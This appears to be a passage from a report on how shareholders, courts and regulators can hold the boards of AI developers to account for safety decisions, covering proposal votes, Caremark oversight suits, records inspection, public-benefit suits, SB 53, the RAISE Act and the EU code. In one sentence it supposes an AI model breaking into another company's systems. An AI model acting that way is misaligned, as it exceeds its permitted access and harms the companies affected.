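| Shareholder proposal | Small shareholders of listed companies | Usually nothing, since most proposals are requests | Once a year |
| Records inspection | Any shareholder with a proper purpose | Board minutes and some board papers | Usually after harm |
| Oversight lawsuit | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Payments to the company, or governance reforms | After harm |
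| Lawsuit over a public benefit corporation's balancing | Shareholders above an ownership threshold | A court order, in principle | Before or after, if they learn of the decision |
| State AI laws | State attorneys general | Publication, incident reports and fines | Mostly after a breach |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Information, fines, and restriction or withdrawal of a model | Before or after release |

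### Votes on board oversight of AI

Under federal Rule 14a-8, someone who has held $2,000 of a listed company's stock for three years can put a proposal on the ballot at its annual meeting. Directors can ignore most proposals even if a majority votes for them. The rule also lets companies leave out proposals about ordinary business, and a company would probably argue that launching a particular model is ordinary business. Shareholders have instead asked for reports or changes to the board's structure.

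In 2024, Amazon shareholders voted on a proposal to create a committee of independent directors to address human rights risks from AI. The committee could have met employees, customers and suppliers and hired its own experts, according to PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations. GeekWire's *Amazon shareholders reject all 14 proposals* reported that the proposal failed, along with every other outside proposal on the ballot. The most popular ones, on warehouse conditions and unions, won around 30% of the vote, according to GeekWire's *Amazon shareholder proposals on warehouse and union issues lead voting*, so the AI proposal won less.

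Alphabet's shareholders voted that year on a smaller change. The proposal would have amended the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter to make the committee responsible for overseeing the company's AI activities and ensuring that management fully carried out the company's AI Principles. PRI records a 7.40% vote in favor.

The table gives these results and the main related votes since then.

| Meeting | Request | Votes in favor |
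|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | New board committee on AI and human rights | Failed, with less than about 30% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | AI oversight in the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter | 7.40% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Independent assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | 10.27% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 13.36% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on human rights due diligence | 26.34% |
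| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.73% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 12.21% |

The figure for Amazon's 2025 vote comes from PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*. Microsoft published its own results, and Alphabet's 2026 figures come from its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of listed companies.

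None of these proposals was mainly about the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover. Even the 2026 proposal to Alphabet, quoted in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, asked for oversight of AI risks "that may impact the human rights of users and other stakeholders". Such a committee might also have asked about tests of whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, but the votes don't show how many investors would support a committee created to oversee catastrophic risks.

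On December 8, 2026, Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on human rights due diligence. The proposal asks for a report on how well the company detects misuse of its AI and cloud services by customers such as armed forces. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says the filers' combined holdings are more than $300 million, almost four times the previous year's total. The group complains that Microsoft found one serious misuse only in a second review, after journalists had reported it. If the proposal passed and Microsoft complied, directors would learn more about how customers use existing products but would gain no new say over the next model.

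Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* lists four shareholder proposals on Amazon's 2026 ballot, none of them on board oversight of AI. Some investors objected that the company had left other proposals out. According to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, they raised this in a campaign over the re-election of Stonesifer, a director since 1997 and a member of the committee they held responsible. Electing directors gives shareholders more power than making requests, because the result determines who sits on the board. But every nominee won a majority, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*.

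### Why Alphabet's founders decide the result

At Amazon and Microsoft, each share has one vote. Alphabet has three classes of stock: Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold almost all the Class B shares. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data company sec-api.io, Class B made up 6.9% of the shares and 58.9% of the votes. Larry Page held 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, so the two founders together held a majority.

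The proposal to add AI oversight to the Audit Committee's charter would have failed even if every Class A shareholder had voted for it, because together they held 41.1% of all votes. BlackRock, the largest outside investor disclosed, held 2.5% of the votes.

The founders' control only partly explains the proposal's 3.73% support. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so the analysis estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B vote went against the proposal. About 12.37 billion votes counted, including abstentions. Subtracting 8.36 billion Class B votes leaves about 4.01 billion, of which 461 million, or 11.5%, supported the proposal. Most outside investors therefore seem to have opposed it or abstained. By the same method, 95.9% of them supported giving every share one vote, a proposal that received only 31.1% in the official count.

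Outside investors may have agreed with Alphabet that the full board should oversee AI, or they may have thought that an audit committee was the wrong body to do it. Their support was higher, at an estimated 37.6%, for a report on how the company oversees the data used to train AI. Investors may want information about AI without wanting to reorganize the board.

Alphabet's new Risk and Compliance Committee resulted from the antitrust settlement, so the pension funds that sued deserve the credit for it. The analysis suggests instead that the charter proposal may have influenced Alphabet before the vote, because the company cited the committee when it opposed the proposal.

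### The proposed end of the shareholder proposal rule

Shareholders may soon lose their right under federal law to make these requests. In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. The SEC must consider public comments before adopting the change. If the rule were rescinded, state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether a proposal had to appear on the ballot.

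The plan would also weaken shareholders who organize a vote without the company's help. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains that a company could leave such a proposal out of its voting materials and still cast the votes entrusted to it against the proposal, unless individual shareholders ticked a box to prevent this. A companion plan would abolish the notices that large investors must currently use to file their campaign letters with the SEC. The human rights campaigners at Microsoft filed one in October.

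Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 despite the SEC's plan, Holloway (2026) reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. The pressure for proposal rights therefore doesn't come only from religious and labor investors. The same group also filed the 2026 proposal on AI training data at Alphabet.

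Even under the existing rule, Alphabet could probably keep another proposal on AI oversight off its ballot for three years. A company can exclude a proposal for that long if it received less than 5% of the vote the first time, and the minimum is higher for later votes.

### When directors are liable for failing to look

Shareholders who can't win a vote may still be able to sue. The relevant duty comes mainly from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision by Delaware's Court of Chancery about a healthcare company that had paid roughly $250 million over improper payments to doctors and related charges. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information. He wrote that they would be liable only for a sustained or systematic failure to do so, and warned that such a claim might be the hardest in corporate law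 to win.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A shareholder has to show either that directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system or that they had one and consciously ignored it. Either way, the directors must have known they weren't doing their job, so carelessness isn't enough.

For years, courts dismissed almost all these claims at an early stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of a strong one. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company pointed out that it had safety manuals, that government inspectors visited its plants, and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court still let the case proceed, because none of this was a system for the directors themselves to monitor food safety.

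The board had no committee for the subject, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but board minutes from the same period contained no sign that directors had heard about them. The court inferred from those gaps that the board had made no good-faith effort to oversee a risk central to the business. The case later settled for $60 million.

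Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of its 737 Max killed 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the shareholders' main claim go forward, partly because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and didn't regularly discuss safety. The case settled for $237.5 million.

An AI developer whose directors never discussed dangerous capabilities would resemble Blue Bell. The comparison fits Anthropic and OpenAI best, because advanced AI is their central business, as ice cream was Blue Bell's. Amazon has many other businesses, so its directors could argue that the safety of one kind of model wasn't central enough to require its own reporting system. That argument would get harder to make as AI brought in more of the company's revenue.

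But any of these boards could defend itself by showing that it had an oversight system and used it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Microsoft's committee on responsible AI and Anthropic's safety and risk committee would all help their directors in court, even if the committees had never delayed a model's release. The duty of oversight gives companies a reason to create committees, but much less reason to make them cautious.

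### Why these lawsuits rarely succeed

An oversight suit belongs to the company, so a shareholder must usually ask the board to bring it or show specific reasons why too many directors couldn't decide that request fairly. Shareholders have to show those reasons before they can demand the other side's internal documents. Any money the directors or their insurers pay goes to the company, so a victim of an AI-assisted attack who owned no shares would receive nothing from the suit.

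Courts also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. In a 2009 decision about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable merely for failing to recognize the extent of a risk. The directors of a developer that lawfully released a model and misjudged the danger could rely on that reasoning, even if the result was much worse than a bank's losses. New AI safety laws may weaken their defense, since a board that ignored violations of those laws could no longer call the problem a pure business judgment.

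Shareholders generally can't recover anything until the company has suffered a loss, so suing is a remedy for a catastrophe or a scandal. Before a release, it mainly affects directors who worry about being sued later. Executives have reason to worry too, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers also have a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility. A security chief at Amazon who receives a report about a dangerous model might therefore have a personal legal reason to pass it on, although Amazon's framework doesn't require anyone to tell the board.

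These are all Delaware decisions. Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are incorporated in Delaware, but Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State. Washington courts often look to Delaware cases for guidance but are not bound by them, so a suit against Microsoft's directors would be somewhat less predictable.

### What the minutes reveal

Marchand obtained the minutes of Blue Bell's board before suing, so he could describe what the board had failed to discuss. Delaware lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They don't have to own a large stake, but they need some credible basis for suspicion. A news report that a company's model had broken into another company's systems might be enough.

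In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the range of company records that shareholders can normally inspect. The law now lists these records, which include minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with actions they took. A shareholder must describe the purpose of the request and the records sought "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. Shareholders usually can't get emails and other informal messages. A court can order further records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and provides clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary.

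Suppose management briefs directors on an alarming biology test and the directors decide to do nothing. The minutes should record the meeting, but the company might argue that it doesn't have to hand over the slides because they weren't connected with any "action". If a company has failed to keep minutes, a court can order it to hand over the closest equivalent, but a briefing by telephone might have left no record at all.

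The prospect of inspection gives directors conflicting incentives. Since *Marchand*, lawyers have had good reason to advise boards to discuss their most serious risks regularly and record that they did. But detailed minutes of a disagreement could help someone prove that directors ignored a warning, so a cautious secretary might record that the board "discussed model safety" and leave out the doubts of a director who wanted to wait.

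OpenAI's structure makes the most important records even harder for investors to get, because the SSC belongs to the nonprofit Foundation. Investors in the business have a right to inspect its records, but that right presumably doesn't cover the minutes of a committee of its parent. A state attorney general would have a much better chance of getting them.

Microsoft's shareholders have inspection rights under Washington's own statute, which also covers excerpts from board minutes. Delaware's 2025 changes don't apply to them.

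### Who can enforce a public mission

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business, so their shareholders can also sue directors under Delaware law for failing to balance returns against the public benefit. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

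Listing therefore makes it much easier for small shareholders to sue. In an unlisted company, they would have to find enough other investors to reach 2% of the shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for Anthropic, 2% would cost $30 billion. Once the company's shares trade on Nasdaq, a group holding $2 million of them could sue, an amount that many pension funds and some wealthy individuals could afford. That is also far below the 10% of certain voting shares that outsiders need to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement.

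Shareholders would find it much harder to win a lawsuit than to qualify to bring one. The statute protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed, had no conflict of interest and didn't choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that read a Risk Report and accepted a small chance of disaster could probably meet that test. Companies can also protect directors from paying damages for many mistakes, which would leave shareholders to seek a court order changing the decision.

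The people the public benefit is supposed to protect can't bring this claim unless they own enough shares. Under Delaware law, directors owe them no duty merely because the company's public purpose concerns them. Shareholders could also use the claim to argue that the board gave too much weight to safety and too little to returns.

Courts have had little chance to work out what the balance requires. The Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, reported that few public benefit corporations are publicly traded, and that those few, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. It also reported that shareholders generally don't prefer the form, because it gives the board more power than it gives them.

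A state attorney general normally enforces a nonprofit's mission. Donors usually can't, partly because a charity could otherwise be sued by everyone who had ever given it money. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, tried to get around this by claiming that the company's leaders had broken commitments tied to his donations. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit over the company's move away from its original form (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

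A jury verdict doesn't bar all donors from suing, but an ordinary member of the public has very little chance of winning if even a wealthy co-founder with a direct connection to the original promises can't. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, remain the outsiders with the clearest authority to enforce its mission.

### What California, New York and the European Union require

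Regulators can act without owning shares or waiting for a company to lose money. The new rules in California, New York and the European Union all address internal governance, but they leave companies a lot of freedom to decide what role the board plays.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published in July 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 |
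| Governance | Describe the internal practices that ensure the company follows its framework | Similar to California's requirement | Assign oversight to the board or another suitable independent body, and other duties to executives and auditors |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Deadlines vary with the seriousness of the incident |
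| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main obligations apply to developers that use a very large amount of computing power to train models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The law doesn't require directors to approve either document.

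It does give directors some information, though. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report their concerns anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if nobody has broken a rule. Directors accused in a report don't receive it under this provision.

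The Californian law could fill a gap at Microsoft and Amazon, whose frameworks don't guarantee that employees' concerns will reach a director. It wouldn't help much in the week before a launch, because a warning could wait almost three months for the next quarterly report. But a director who had received the warning could no longer plausibly claim not to have known about it, and shareholders might later find a record of it in the board's papers.

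SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises legally enforceable, since California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company doesn't follow its published framework. If a framework required a board vote, skipping the vote could be a violation. Amazon has never promised to consult directors, so it could hardly be penalized on this basis for not consulting them. The law may therefore discourage companies from promising their boards a larger role.

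Companies can also choose which document their legal obligations apply to. OpenAI wrote a new framework for the Californian and European rules, but left the board's power to reverse a launch decision in its older, separate Preparedness Framework. The new framework refers to the older one, but it is unclear whether this would let California enforce every promise in the Preparedness Framework.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreement to bring it closer to California's law. The final version creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office could give New York specialists who know which questions to ask about a framework, although the state's attorney general brings the cases.

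The federal government may challenge both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European rules come closest to requiring a role for the board. Signatories to the code, including all five companies, agree to separate oversight of severe risks from management of them. The code calls for a supervisory body, people who provide it with assurance, and someone in senior management who supports and monitors risk management but doesn't run the business activities that create the risk. Companies must give all these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Amazon's framework sends a dangerous finding to the executive whose team built the model, so it doesn't on its own show that oversight is separate from management.

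A company that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they release it. The Commission can request more information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This is a much stronger power than either state law gives its regulators.

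The difference in penalties is just as large. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The European maximum is 3% of revenue, which would be about $12 billion for Alphabet, based on its 2025 revenue of $402.8 billion.

### What outsiders gain from a visible board

When a company publishes its board's role in safety decisions, outsiders know which director to question, which they can't be sure of if it attributes every decision to "senior leadership". Shareholders can vote against a committee's chair, a regulator can ask to meet the chair, and a journalist can ask whether the committee saw a disputed test result. A published role also gives directors more reason to ask questions themselves, because a court may later examine what they did with the answers.

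The legal routes can reinforce one another. A law that requires reports to directors creates a record, a shareholder may obtain part of that record, and a court can then compare what directors knew with what they did. Blue Bell's minutes mattered because they omitted warnings that the company's managers had received. At an AI company, a shareholder could similarly compare the dates of alarming findings in published test results with the dates of board discussions.

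But outsiders would usually make that comparison long after the release. OpenAI's committee hasn't disclosed whether it ever stopped a model. Companies remove sensitive details from published reports, and a shareholder who inspects minutes may have to keep them confidential. Public shareholders at Alphabet and Anthropic couldn't remove the directors even if they saw everything. A visible safety committee could even make outsiders less watchful if they assumed it was examining results it had never received.

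Legal exposure can also lead directors to protect themselves in court without making the public any safer from a model. A board worried about lawsuits might hire a law firm to confirm that it had followed its procedures, even though an independent biologist could tell it more about the danger.

Members of the public who want a pause can lobby directors, complain to a regulator or buy shares, but they still need someone else to act. New York's legislature came closer to a legal limit in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Changes negotiated with the governor removed that prohibition, which only the state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce.
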